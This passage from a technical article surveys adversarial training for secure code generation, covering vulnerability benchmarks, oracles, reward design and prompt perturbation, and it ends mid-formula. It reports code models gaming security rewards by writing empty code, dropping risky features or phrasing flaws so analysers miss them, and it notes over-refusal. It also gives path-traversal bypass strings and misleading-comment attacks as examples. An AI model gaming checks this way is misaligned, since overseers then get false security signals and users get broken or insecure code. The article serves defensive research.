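# Adversarial training for secure code generation

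## Insecure generated code and the idea of adversarial training

Adversarial training for secure code generation is a family of methods for reducing security flaws in the code that language models write or edit. Developers search for requests that often lead a model to write insecure code, train the model to answer those requests securely, and in some versions repeat the search on the improved model. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, which became harder to fool when trained on deliberately altered pictures.

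A short request can show the kind of flaw at stake. Suppose a programmer asks for a Python function that reads settings from a file in YAML, a plain-text format for configuration. PyYAML, a common library for this, offers two calls that look almost the same:

```python
settings = yaml.load(f, Loader=yaml.Loader)
settings = yaml.safe_load(f)
```

Both lines return the same settings from an ordinary file. But the loader in the first line can also build arbitrary Python objects, so anyone who controls the file can add a tag that makes the program run any command they choose. `yaml.safe_load` accepts only plain values such as numbers, strings and lists. A test of whether the function reads the settings will pass with either line, and the request contained nothing about security.

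Security engineers classify this flaw as CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a numbered catalogue of types of security flaw, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Other entries include CWE-89, SQL injection, in which a user's text becomes part of a database command, and CWE-79, cross-site scripting, in which a user's text enters a web page unsanitized and runs as code in a visitor's browser. Each CWE describes a type of mistake rather than a particular bug, so researchers can count a model's failures by CWE, write an automatic check for each one, and write prompts likely to elicit it. In *AI-Generated Code Security Study 2026*, Cankurt (2026) gave 89 prompts to six language models, and 14 of the confirmed flaws fell under CWE-502.

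### How much generated code is insecure

Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, has tested code models since July 2025. Help Net Security's *AI can write your code, but nearly half of it may be insecure* (2025) describes the first edition, for which the company wrote 80 code-completion tasks that a model can solve securely or insecurely. The prompts contain no advice about security. In October 2026, Veracode (2026) reported that 18 models produced secure code on 62% of tasks on average, up from 56% in July. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%. Almost all of the output was syntactically valid, so the insecure code looks finished, as in the YAML case.

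The size of the improvement is less certain than the headline suggests. In July, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) described the 56% as an average over more than 100 models and four rounds of testing, whereas 62% is the mean of the 18 models in the October ranking, so part of the rise may come from the change of sample. Veracode also presents 73% as an advance on a record of 68%, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, which would make the gain one percentage point in a year.

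The share of secure code varies more by type of flaw than by model. Veracode reports that 87% of the code was secure for cryptography (CWE-327) and 84% for SQL injection, but only 18% for basic cross-site scripting (CWE-80) and 13% for log injection (CWE-117), in which an attacker's text forges entries in a program's log. These four figures average about 50%, so they seem to cover a wider set of models than the 62% figure does. Veracode argues that a model can fix cross-site scripting by recognizing a pattern, while log injection requires following data through several functions. This is plausible, but the release offers no experiment to support it. The release also advises customers to pair a cheaper model with Veracode's own scanner, so the company has a commercial interest in the findings. Veracode tested the models without the agents, tools and reviewers that surround them in practice,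 so its rates do not estimate the share of flawed code in finished software.

The security firm Theori examined whole applications instead. *What Type of Security Flaws Does AI Code Produce?* (Leano, 2026) describes a scan of 28 codebases, some generated from casual prompts, some from careful specifications, and one an existing system that an AI had rewritten to make it more secure. *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, published under the name of Theori's scanning product, Xint, reports 434 flaws. Resource exhaustion, such as a missing limit on the number of requests, made up 21% of them, and faulty authorization 20%. The team found little SQL injection or cross-site scripting in the 27 new applications, though it had expected both to be widespread. The models had mostly used database calls that keep data separate from commands. Injection did appear in the large rewritten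 system. Authorization flaws that let a user reach other people's data also made up a larger share of findings there, 28% compared with 11% in the small applications.

Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, said in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* that models still struggle with flaws that require "system-level understanding". Whether a service needs an upload limit, and what that limit should be, depends on how much traffic it must handle, which the code often doesn't specify. An automatic check that examines one function at a time can detect a missing sanitizer, and a model can learn from the result, but the check can't detect that a service lacks a sensible limit.

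Theori's figures deserve at least as much caution as Veracode's. The study covers only one large application and has no human-written code for comparison, and Theori sells the scanner that produced the counts. Xint also describes the validation inconsistently, mentioning proof-of-concept exploits in one passage but stating in another that nobody ran the findings as live exploits. Other studies contradict the claim that injection has become rare. *AI generated code found to produce predictable weaknesses* (Bushell-Embling, 2026) reports that the training company Secure Code Warrior found injection among the most common flaws in 1,760 codebases from 16 models, and injection accounted for 37% of findings in Cankurt's study. Some of this disagreement may come from the breadth of the term "injection". Veracode's results for SQL injection and log injection are 71 points apart, so the term includes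 some flaws that current models mostly avoid and others that they mostly commit.

### Honest requests and malicious ones

A code model can write insecure code in response to an honest request, as in the YAML example, and the remedy is to write a secure program instead. It can also comply with a malicious request, such as one for ransomware, where the usual remedy is to refuse. Adversarial training for secure code addresses insecure responses to honest requests, and malicious requests come up mainly where researchers train against both.

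*Peer Pressure* (2026) trains attackers and defenders together. In its code experiments, the attacking model starts from a development task, a kind of flaw to provoke, and real files as they were before a security patch. In its separate safety experiment, the attacker starts from a single harmful behaviour.

Training a model against malicious requests is known to cause over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a programmer might ask for a test that submits an SQL injection string to their own login form, to confirm that the form rejects it. A model that judges danger too crudely will refuse because the request contains attack code, even though its purpose is defensive. A reward that counts only flaws and harm can encourage over-refusal, because a model that declines to answer writes no insecure code and so receives the full reward.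 To detect over-refusal, researchers need harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as those in XSTest, a test suite for exaggerated safety behaviour that *Peer Pressure* cites.

### The min-max problem

Ordinary training chooses a model's parameters, written θ, so that its average loss over a set of examples is small. Adversarial training aims for a small loss on the worst allowed version of each example:

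$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\max_{x'\in A(x)} L(\theta; x')\right]$$

Here x is a coding request drawn from a distribution D, A(x) is the set of versions of x that the attacker may use, and L is the loss. The attacker is a rule, model or person that looks for inputs on which the defender, the model in training, fails. This search corresponds to the inner maximum, and training the defender corresponds to the outer minimum.

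For code, a natural loss is the probability that the model's answer contains a flaw:

$$L(\theta; x') = \Pr_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x')}\left[S(y)\neq\varnothing\right]$$

In this expression, π<sub>θ</sub> is the model, y is a program it writes in response to x′, and S(y) is the list of flaws that an automatic check, called an oracle, finds in y. *PROSEC* (Xu, Su et al., 2025) uses a static analyser as its oracle. The analyser inspects code without running it and returns a list of CWEs, and the code counts as secure if the list is empty. Because a blank file contains no flaws, a model could minimise this loss by writing nothing. Practical methods therefore add a term or data that rewards working programs.

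To see what the inner maximum changes, suppose that a model answers the plain YAML request insecurely 10% of the time, but 80% of the time when the surrounding file already contains an old call to `yaml.load`. Ordinary training on the plain request uses a loss of 0.1. If the attacker finds the version with the old call, adversarial training uses a loss of 0.8 and updates the parameters to reduce that loss.

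The difficulty is finding that version. For images, the allowed set is usually every picture in which no pixel has changed by more than some small amount. Pixel values are numbers, so an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture and change each pixel in the direction that increases the loss. Text, however, consists of discrete tokens, and a small step away from the token `load` does not lead to another token. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, give this as a reason for steering a model with continuous vectors instead of words, since gradient descent can adjust the vectors directly. An attacker also can't try every prompt, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10<sup>47</sup> ways to fill just ten positions.

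Each trial also takes a lot of computation, because the loss is a probability that the attacker has to estimate by sampling programs. He and Vechev sample 25 programs per test scenario to compute the share that is secure. If the true share is one half, an estimate from 25 independent programs has a standard error of ten percentage points. An attacker that compares hundreds of prompts on such estimates and keeps those with the lowest secure share will keep some that scored low only by chance.

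A(x) is harder to define for coding requests than for images. A slightly altered picture of a cat clearly still shows a cat, but it is less clear which changes to a coding request leave the task the same. Renaming a variable or inserting code that never runs doesn't change what a program does. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) instead alter the comments and descriptions around the code, while keeping the task and its tests fixed. One of their alterations turns the advice to validate inputs into an instruction to disable validation. A model that then omits validation has arguably followed its instructions. If A(x) includes such changes, a robust model must overrule some instructions. If it excludes them, the model only has to cope with unhelpful wording.

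In practice, researchers replace the full set A(x) with a finite set of candidates C(x) that some attacker can produce, and train on the worst of those. Since C(x) lies inside A(x),

$$\max_{x'\in C(x)} L(\theta; x')\ \leq\ \max_{x'\in A(x)} L(\theta; x').$$

The training therefore pushes down a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the true worst case can stay high. *ShellForge* (2026), a paper on detecting webshells (scripts that intruders leave on a server to control it), makes this point about attackers that apply hand-written transformations, because they can challenge the defender only with the operators on their list. When an attack finds few failures, the model may be robust or the attacker may be weak, and the result alone does not show which.

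### Earlier methods with fixed data

Researchers usually compare adversarial training with two methods from ETH Zurich that learn from a fixed collection of past security fixes. The earlier method, SVEN, learns from 803 pairs of C, C++ and Python functions that He and Vechev gathered, each showing a function before and after a fix, across nine CWEs. They inspected the pairs by hand because code changes that repair a flaw often include unrelated edits.

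SVEN leaves the weights of the code model untouched. It learns two prefixes, short sequences of vectors that enter the model ahead of the prompt and influence everything the model generates afterwards. One prefix steers towards secure code and the other towards insecure code, and the added parameters amount to roughly 0.1% of the model's own. The training loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + w_{\mathrm{CT}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CT}} + w_{\mathrm{KL}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

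The loss terms apply to different parts of a program. In code that the fix changed, L<sub>LM</sub> trains the model to produce the new version with the secure prefix and the old version with the insecure prefix, while L<sub>CT</sub> contrasts the two prefixes so that each becomes less likely to produce the other's version. In unchanged code, L<sub>KL</sub> keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to the original ones, which preserves its ability to write working programs. In one training pair, the fix adds a single call that sanitizes text before it reaches a web page, and the security terms apply only to that edit.

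The share of secure outputs from the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model rose from 59.1% to 92.3% with the secure prefix and fell to 36.8% with the insecure one. He and Vechev call this second use "adversarial testing", but "adversarial" has a different sense here. They degrade the model on purpose to see how insecure it can become, rather than searching for difficult prompts to train on.

He, Vero and colleagues (2024) introduced SafeCoder in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*. SafeCoder changes the model itself during instruction tuning, the stage at which a language model learns to follow requests. They also replaced manual inspection with an automatic pipeline. Starting from 145 million public code changes on GitHub, they used keywords and size limits to select about 150,000 that might repair a flaw. The static analyser CodeQL could process 25,000 of the repositories concerned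 and confirmed 1,211 repairs. After rebalancing and cleaning, 465 remained, covering 23 CWEs and six programming languages. For each pair of flawed and repaired code, GPT-4 then wrote a request that described what the code should do but left out its security features.

Each SafeCoder example thus contains a request i, a secure program and an insecure one. A mask m equals 1 on the tokens where the two programs differ and 0 elsewhere. In one example, both programs generate an encryption key, and only the key length differs, 2048 bits against 1024. Training minimizes

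$$-\sum_t m^{\mathrm{sec}}_t \log P(o^{\mathrm{sec}}_t \mid o^{\mathrm{sec}}_{<t}, i)\ -\ \sum_t m^{\mathrm{vul}}_t \log\left(1-P(o^{\mathrm{vul}}_t \mid o^{\mathrm{vul}}_{<t}, i)\right).$$

The left-hand sum raises the probability of the secure tokens, and the right-hand sum, an unlikelihood loss, lowers the probability of the insecure ones. In the same run, the model also trains on ordinary instructions with the standard loss, so that it learns to be both useful and secure. He et al. added SVEN's data to their own, for 1,268 examples in all, and reached a security rate of about 90% on their main tests. On StarCoder-1B, a small code model, the full method produced secure code 92.1% of the time, compared with 79.9% without the masks and 87.0% without the unlikelihood loss.

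The gains mostly stopped at the kinds of flaw in the training data. On CWEs that SafeCoder had not covered, the security rate of StarCoder-1B slipped from 61.4% to 57.4%, two other models barely moved, and only Mistral-7B improved clearly, from 57.7% to 67.4%. More mining would help only so far. Xu and colleagues point out that programmers avoid most insecure practices before they submit their code, so those mistakes never enter the public record. The collection also stays the same whichever model is in training. It contains mistakes that people once made and later repaired, which need not be the mistakes that a particular model makes now. (Rewording the prompts exposes further weaknesses in both methods, as Tessa and colleagues later found.)

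### Three degrees of adversarial training

Papers use the word "adversarial" for procedures that follow the min-max problem with varying degrees of closeness. The procedures differ in how often the attacker targets the current version of the model.

The simplest procedure is to attack the starting model θ<sub>0</sub> once, collect a batch of hard prompts and train on it, as Xu and colleagues do. A general language model writes requests likely to elicit code with a given CWE, the target model answers them, and the analyser picks out the insecure answers. The target model then repairs its own code and is trained to prefer the repaired version. These requests drew 25 times as much vulnerable code as an ordinary set of coding instructions. Unlike SafeCoder's collection, the batch reflects the starting model's own failures, but it stays fixed as training changes θ, so it may miss the prompts that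 later become the worst.

Repeated rounds address this by attacking each new version. After k rounds the attacker searches for prompts x′<sub>k</sub> on which θ<sub>k</sub> fails, and training on them gives the next model:

$$x'_k \approx \arg\max_{x'\in A(x)} L(\theta_k; x'), \qquad \theta_{k+1} \approx \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta; x'_k)\right]$$

Each round requires sampling and checking new code, so the total work grows with the number of rounds. A model trained only on its latest failures may also forget what it learned earlier, which is a reason to keep older prompts in the training mixture.

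Co-training goes further and gives the attacker parameters φ of its own, which learn alongside the defender's. With q<sub>φ</sub> for the distribution of prompts that the attacker writes, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q_\phi}\left[L(\theta; x')\right].$$

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes how adversarial training works, though it concerns attacks on language models in general rather than code in particular. The attacker first trains alone against a frozen defender, because an ordinary language model tends to refuse to write attacks. The two then take turns updating, each for a set number of steps while the other stays frozen. The defender's score on each attempt is 1 − A, where A measures the attack's success, so whatever helps one side hurts the other. The paper compares this with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces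 fake images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

An attacker trained against a single defender may settle on a few tricks that work against it, and the defender may then learn to block little beyond those tricks. *Peer Pressure* trains populations of attackers and defenders instead of a single pair. In any set-up, testing a defender against the attacker it trained with tends to overstate how well it defends, so a fairer test uses an attacker held out of training.

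## Building an automatic check for insecure code

The loss in the min-max problem depends on the flaws that the oracle finds, so developers have to choose an oracle first. Its verdicts determine which prompts count as hard, which answers get a reward and when training appears to have worked. If the oracle can't detect some type of flaw, the attacker will discard the prompts that provoke it, the model will get full reward for code that contains it, and the final evaluation will miss it.

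Oracles can disagree even on a very short program. This function returns a note that belongs to a logged-in user:

```python
import os

def read_note(user, name):
    path = os.path.join("notes", user, name)
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

The flaw is path traversal (CWE-22). If Ana asks for the note `../bob/diary.txt`, the path leads out of her folder and the function returns Bob's diary. A common but inadequate repair deletes every `../` from the name. Ana can get around it by asking for `....//bob/diary.txt`, because deleting the `../` inside that string leaves another `../`. The table gives the likely reports on both versions.

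| Oracle | Function as written | With every `../` deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern-matching analyser | No flaw | No flaw |
| Data-flow analyser | No flaw in the function alone; path traversal if the code includes a web page that passes in `name` | The same |
| Judging model | Path traversal | Often no flaw, because the repair looks right |
| Learned reward model, asked about CWE-22 | Vulnerable | Could go either way |
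| Unit test that reads Ana's own note | Pass | Pass |
| Exploit that requests `../bob/diary.txt` | Exploitable | Not exploitable |

### Static analysers

Bandit, a free analyser for Python, looks for risky constructs in a program's syntax tree, and Semgrep matches code against a library of written rules. Neither has much to match in `read_note`, because ordinary programs routinely open files whose names are stored in variables. CodeQL follows data from where it enters a program to where it could do harm, but this function on its own contains no entry point. Flaws of omission, such as the missing limits that Theori often found, are even harder to detect.

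Analysers also detect only the flaws for which someone has written a rule. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) added GPT-4o as a second checker because CodeQL covers only some of the 25 CWEs under study. Analysers with different rule sets can also lead to opposite conclusions. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), CodeQL found 29 distinct CWEs in C and C++ code from an assistant set up to write securely, and 37 in code from an ordinary assistant. The commercial analyser Snyk Code found slightly more in the first assistant's code, 12 compared with 10.

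*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) compared alerts from Bandit and Semgrep with independent checks on working programs from three models. On SecEvalPlus, a set of Python tasks with security tests, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that failed those tests. On BaxBench, which runs real exploits against running web applications, 38.6% of the flagged applications from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash were exploitable, compared with 41.0% of all its working applications, so an alert did not help predict whether an attack would succeed. The analysers caught 80% to 94% of the insecure programs on RiskyPy, but its designers had kept only tasks whose solutions trigger alerts, and a judging model classified 39% to 52% of the flagged programs as safe. These results apply to two fast analysers with untuned rules, and CodeQL might do better.

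Analysers are attractive because they are fast. Starting the program takes most of the time, so Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, packed many snippets into each request to Amazon's CodeGuru analyser and checked thousands in under a minute, or a few hundredths of a second each.

A model in training can exploit an analyser by writing the same flaw in a form that no rule covers. For example, a rule that flags `shell=True` in a Python call won't match `subprocess.run(["sh", "-c", cmd])`, which also runs `cmd` in a shell.

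### Judging models and learned reward models

A judging model is a general language model instructed to look for flaws. It can take the code's purpose into account, so it may detect a missing permission check that leaves no pattern in the text. Checking each program takes at least one model call, and it's hard to establish how reliable the answers are. Lunghi and colleagues asked two experienced engineers to label 50 programs as secure or insecure, and the engineers agreed on only 33. Their GPT-5.1 judge agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%. On the 33 programs where the engineers agreed, the judge gave the same label as they did for 28.

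People agree much more often when the question is narrower. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had reviewers check each program for one named CWE. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.94. It was 0.36 for the engineers, who had to decide whether a program contained any exploitable flaw. Narrower questions seem to help models too. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o often presented a redirect function as secure although an attacker could bypass its address check, and neither CodeQL nor Semgrep flagged the function. GPT-4o found the problem once a prompt mentioned the risk of open redirects.

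A learned reward model is a smaller model trained specifically to judge whether code is secure. It costs less to run than a large commercial model used as a judge, but it can reproduce errors in its training labels. Both kinds of model can be misled by text that has no effect on the program. For example, adding the comment `# the caller has already validated name` may change the verdict. A code model that generates thousands of answers can produce such misleading text by chance and then repeat it.

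### Tests and exploits that run the code

A functional unit test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It runs quickly, but someone has to write one for every task. It also doesn't check how the program handles any other inputs, so `read_note` passes. A model can cheat by recognizing the test inputs and returning stored answers.

An exploit is a test with a malicious input. A successful exploit is strong evidence of a flaw, but one that fails may mean either that the program is secure or that the exploit was too simple, as in the last row of the table above. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) used exploits to find flaws that analysers miss. They started with 1,355 Python files, many of them vulnerable by design, of which 654 passed both Bandit and Semgrep. A language model named possible flaws in 235 of those, and an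 agent then wrote and ran attacks in an isolated container. The attacks confirmed or partly confirmed a flaw in 95 files, or 14.5% of the 654. The same small model, GPT-5.4-nano, both proposed the flaws and attacked them, so any flaw it overlooked at the start was never tested.

This kind of checking takes a lot of compute. The agent made five attempts at each suspected flaw, with up to 30 steps per attempt, so one verdict could require 150 model calls. Exploits written in advance, as in BaxBench, take less compute to run but fit only the tasks they were written for. Some methods that train an attacker and a defender together still use exploits to decide the reward.

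### How many "secure" answers are flawed

Modest error rates can put many flawed programs into a training set. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 20% of which contain a flaw, and an analyser misses 40% of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the sound programs. The analyser would pass 840 programs, 80 of them flawed.

| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Sound | 760 | 40 | 800 |
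| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The apparent security rate is 84% and the true rate is 80%, which looks like a small error. But 80 of the 840 passing programs are flawed, so a developer who trains on them as secure examples teaches the model a flaw in 9.5% of cases. With p for the share of flawed programs, m for the share of flaws missed and f for the share of sound programs flagged, the flawed share among passing programs is

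$$\frac{pm}{pm+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Adversarial training makes this worse, because the attacker looks for prompts with a high p, the share of outputs that are flawed. If p is 60%, the same analyser reports a security rate of 62% when the true rate is 40%, and 39% of the programs that pass are flawed.

The error rates also change during training. Suppose that, in the original 1,000 programs, training removes all 120 flaws that the analyser can detect but none of the 80 that it can't. The true security rate rises to 92% and the apparent rate to 95.4%. The analyser now misses every remaining flaw, so more training against it won't help. A developer who adjusted the score using the old error rates would conclude that no flaws were left.

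Firouzi and Ghafari's data show that real error rates can be much higher. Their reviewers examined 1,080 programs by GPT-4o and found the target flaw in 39%. CodeQL caught 34% of the flawed programs, and 67% of its alerts were correct. Semgrep caught 54%, and 52% of its alerts were correct. These numbers imply that about 32% of the programs CodeQL passed were flawed, as were about 30% of those Semgrep passed. Semgrep passed 60% of all programs, close to the 61% in which reviewers didn't find the target flaw, but only because its roughly 190 missed flaws and 210 false alarms nearly cancel out. Keeping only programs that both analysers pass would barely help, since about 30% of those would still be flawed. These estimates are rough, partly because the reviewers looked only for the target CWE, so some of the false alarms may be real flaws of another type. The paper's figures also don't quite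 match each other. It reports that Semgrep agreed with the reviewers on 65% of programs and CodeQL on 61%, but its other figures imply about 63% and 68%.

### Reward gaming

Reward gaming, also called reward hacking, occurs when a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The simplest case is the blank file that passes a security check. A version of `read_note` whose body is `return ""` also passes, because it never opens a file and so can't leak a diary. A model can also drop only the risky part of a task, for example by writing an upload page that rejects every upload.

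Liu and colleagues saw their model learn to answer without any code, so they gave the full reward only to answers that contained secure code and reduced the reward for refusals to 0.8.

Lunghi and colleagues found similar effects without any training, by showing analyser alerts to a model while it wrote code. BaxBench requires a server to listen on an address that other machines can reach, but a Semgrep rule flags that setting. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though their instructions gave priority to the task. With the alerts, the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash applications that were successfully exploited dropped from 32.1% to 22.2%, because the exploits couldn't reach the server. The share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and resisted attack fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

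Broken code can mislead a judging model too. Applying PromSec, an older method that rewrites code to reduce Bandit's findings, to Qwen2.5-Coder-14B raised the share of programs judged safe on RiskyPy from 47.9% to 68.5%, but cut the share that worked from 72.6% to 1.4%.

### SecCoderX: a learned security check with substitutes for tests

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes SecCoderX, which tries to prevent this gaming without unit tests. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new programs throughout training and learns from their scores, so the oracle must score them quickly. SecCoderX checks 2,560 programs per batch, ten for each of 256 prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that analysers are too slow for this, cover too few CWEs and often require code that compiles, which an isolated function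 may not do. The speed problem is partly one of engineering, since *PurpCode* checks code quickly in batches.

Their oracle is a reward model built from Qwen3-8B, a general language model with eight billion parameters. They trained it first on 37,000 labelled code samples, with reasoning written by GPT-4.1, and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. Each training prompt comes with the CWE it is meant to provoke, so the reward model only has to decide whether the answer contains that flaw. Naming the CWE raised its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 64.0 to 67.9.

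Since writing tests for thousands of varied prompts would cost too much, Wu and colleagues compare each new program with the one that the model wrote for the same prompt before training. The reward is

$$r = r_{\mathrm{fmt}} + r_{\mathrm{vul}} + r_{\mathrm{len}} + r_{\mathrm{vul}}\,r_{\mathrm{len}}\,(1+r_{\mathrm{ast}}).$$

The security term r<sub>vul</sub> is 2 if the reward model finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. The length term r<sub>len</sub> is 1 if the number of lines has fallen by at most 30% or grown by at most 50%, −0.5 if it has fallen by 30% to 50%, and −2 beyond those limits. The structure term r<sub>ast</sub> runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the original program's syntax tree survives, ignoring names. Correct formatting adds 1. Some example answers, all correctly formatted, show how the terms combine:

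| Answer | r<sub>vul</sub> | r<sub>len</sub> | r<sub>ast</sub> | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the security check, similar length and structure | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 7.8 |
| The insecure original | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Passes the security check, 40% shorter | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Passes the security check, empty | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |

Empty code now scores worse than insecure code, which removes the simplest way to game the check. But the substitutes for tests can still be wrong. A good repair that replaces a long hand-written routine with one library call can score below the flawed original. Because the structure term ignores names, a version of `read_note` that calls `f.readline()` instead of `f.read()` keeps its full structure score, even though it returns only the first line of the note.

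Wu and colleagues trained three code models and measured them with the Effective Safety Rate, which gives each secure answer credit in proportion to how well it works. Averaged over two security benchmarks, the rate rose from 20.0% to 21.9% for CodeLlama-7B, from 28.4% to 31.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and from 32.5% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The paper's headline gain of about 10% is relative; the absolute gain is about 2 to 3.5 percentage points. One of the benchmarks has no tests, so Gemini-2.5-Flash judged whether the code worked. On the other, CWEval, which runs tests, the 3B Qwen model gained 3.9 points and the 7B Qwen model gained 1.4, while CodeLlama lost 0.9.

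Training mostly preserved general coding ability. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of ordinary programming problems, the share solved on the first attempt rose by 2.3 to 4.6 percentage points for every model. The share solved within ten attempts fell in three of the six comparisons, which may mean that training narrowed the range of solutions the models produced.

The comparison with older methods is less certain. In these experiments, Xu and colleagues' method cut the HumanEval+ score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 79.9% to 59.5%, but Wu and colleagues had trained that model on data made for CodeLlama. When Liu and colleagues tested the same method on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model's score rose from 79.9% to 82.3%.

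Training worked even though this reward model was often wrong. Its average precision on four test sets was 59% and its recall 81%. If half of the test snippets were flawed, as in collections of code before and after a fix, then it wrongly flagged about 55% of the sound ones. Labeling every snippet vulnerable would then have given an F1 score of 66.7, almost as high as the reward model's 67.9. Training can still work because reinforcement learning requires only a difference in average reward. On the same assumption, sound code passes 45% of the time and flawed code 19%, so sound code gets a higher reward over many attempts. This works as long as the errors are fairly random. If the reward model always passes a certain kind of flaw, the code model can learn to write it.

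Wu and colleagues also removed one term of the reward at a time. Without the security term, the average safety rate of the 7B model fell by 6.0 points, roughly back to where it had started. Without the structure term, the share of secure code rose by 2.0 points, functionality fell by 5.6, and the Effective Safety Rate rose by 0.5. The structure term therefore mostly increased functionality and reduced security.

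### Sparse rewards and partial credit

Where tests do exist, they can create a different problem. If a weak model fails every test, all of its answers earn the same reward of zero and it can't learn which were closer to working. Such a reward is called sparse. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, respond with partial credit. A program that parses earns a functional score of 0.2, one that runs without an error 0.4, and one that prints anything 0.6. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. The total reward is

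$$R = 0.6\,R_{\mathrm{func}} + 0.4\,R_{\mathrm{sec}},$$

where R<sub>sec</sub> is 1 if Bandit finds nothing and falls towards 0 as its findings accumulate.

The pilot was small, with 20 test prompts per model and a starting model of 1.3 billion parameters. The best version wrote valid Python on 60% of the prompts, compared with 45% before reinforcement learning, but passed at least one test on only one prompt. Two other versions did worse than the starting model, at 15% and 25%. Bandit found no security issues in any output, so the pilot can't show whether the security term helps. The published average rewards, 0.40 and 0.41, are too low to fit the reward formula, under which any program that parses and passes Bandit should receive at least 0.52. The evaluation may have used a stricter functional score.

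The formula adds security and functionality together, so a model could score higher by ignoring the task than by solving it insecurely. A program that prints a zero and stops earns 0.76, because it runs, produces output and contains no flaw, while a program that passes every test but has the worst security score earns 0.60.

### Choosing oracles for training and evaluation

Training needs to check the same program for both security and functionality. Withholding the security reward until the program passes its tests is safer than adding the two scores, because a program that does nothing then earns no reward for being harmless. Partial credit for functionality can still guide a weak model towards working code. Where no tests exist, checks on length and structure can exclude empty answers, but they can't confirm that the code works.

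Evaluation should use an oracle that played no part in training. Lunghi and colleagues measured how much this matters, although they used alerts as guidance rather than for training. On RiskyPy, analyser-guided methods significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons (four methods on three models). When an independent judge was used instead, the gain in working, secure programs was significant in only two. Evaluating with a different analyser may not be enough, because Bandit and Semgrep share rules for many common flaws.

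*PurpCode* shows how the choice of check can affect a result. Liu and colleagues used CodeGuru both to train their models and for some of the scoring. When CodeGuru did the scoring, their 14-billion-parameter model's rate of secure answers to hostile prompts from rival university teams rose from 47.9% to 79.3%. The rate rose even more on CodeLMSec, a benchmark that uses CodeQL, from 39.6% to 98.4%, so the improvement extends beyond CodeGuru's rules. But on the Python part of CWEval, where the code must also pass tests, it rose only from 48% to 52%. All the paper's scores on this part are multiples of four, which suggests that it has about 25 tasks and that the model gained one.

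Developers can also read a random sample of the programs that passed, looking for one named flaw at a time. If 9.5% of the passing programs are flawed, as in the base-rate example, a sample of 100 will contain nine or ten flawed programs on average, enough to reveal the problem before the programs become training data.

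## Producing hard prompts with rules and an auxiliary model

An oracle identifies flawed programs, but a developer also needs prompts that lead the model to write them. Simple rules can produce these prompts by altering existing ones, and a second language model, called the auxiliary model, can write new ones.

### Altering prompts by rule

Suppose a developer has this completion task, with a test that looks up a known user:

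```python
# Return the database row for this user.
def find_user(db, username):
```

A secure answer keeps the name separate from the database command, as in `db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (username,))`. An insecure answer pastes the name into the command and so allows SQL injection. Both pass the test. Several changes to the prompt leave the task the same:

| Change | Example |
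|---|---|
| Rewording | The comment becomes "Look up one user and return the matching record." |
| Misleading comment | A new line claims that the login form has already checked the username. |
| Renamed variable | `username` becomes `clean_username`. |
| Unused code | The file gains an old function that nothing calls and that builds its query by joining strings. |

The misleading comment and the new variable name make the value look harmless, and the unused function gives the model an insecure pattern to copy. A program can combine these four changes to build 16 versions of the prompt, including the original. The developer samples several answers to each version, runs the oracle on them and adds the versions whose answers have the most flaws to the training set. Some versions will get flawed answers only by chance, so it helps to recheck the chosen ones on fresh samples.

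A big advantage of this approach is that the original test still works, because the function still has to do the same thing. New prompts usually come without tests, so Wu and colleagues had to reward similar length and structure instead.

### Earlier attacks on code models

Researchers used changes like these against earlier code models, many of which read code rather than wrote it. One common task was code summarization, in which a model predicts a function's name from its body. *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether changes that fool a small model also fool large ones.

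They used an attack that Srikant and colleagues had published in 2021. The attack chooses where to alter a program and what to put there by solving

$$\min_{z,u}\ \ell_{\mathrm{attack}}\big((1-z)\cdot P+z\cdot u;\ P,\theta\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i z_i\leq k.$$

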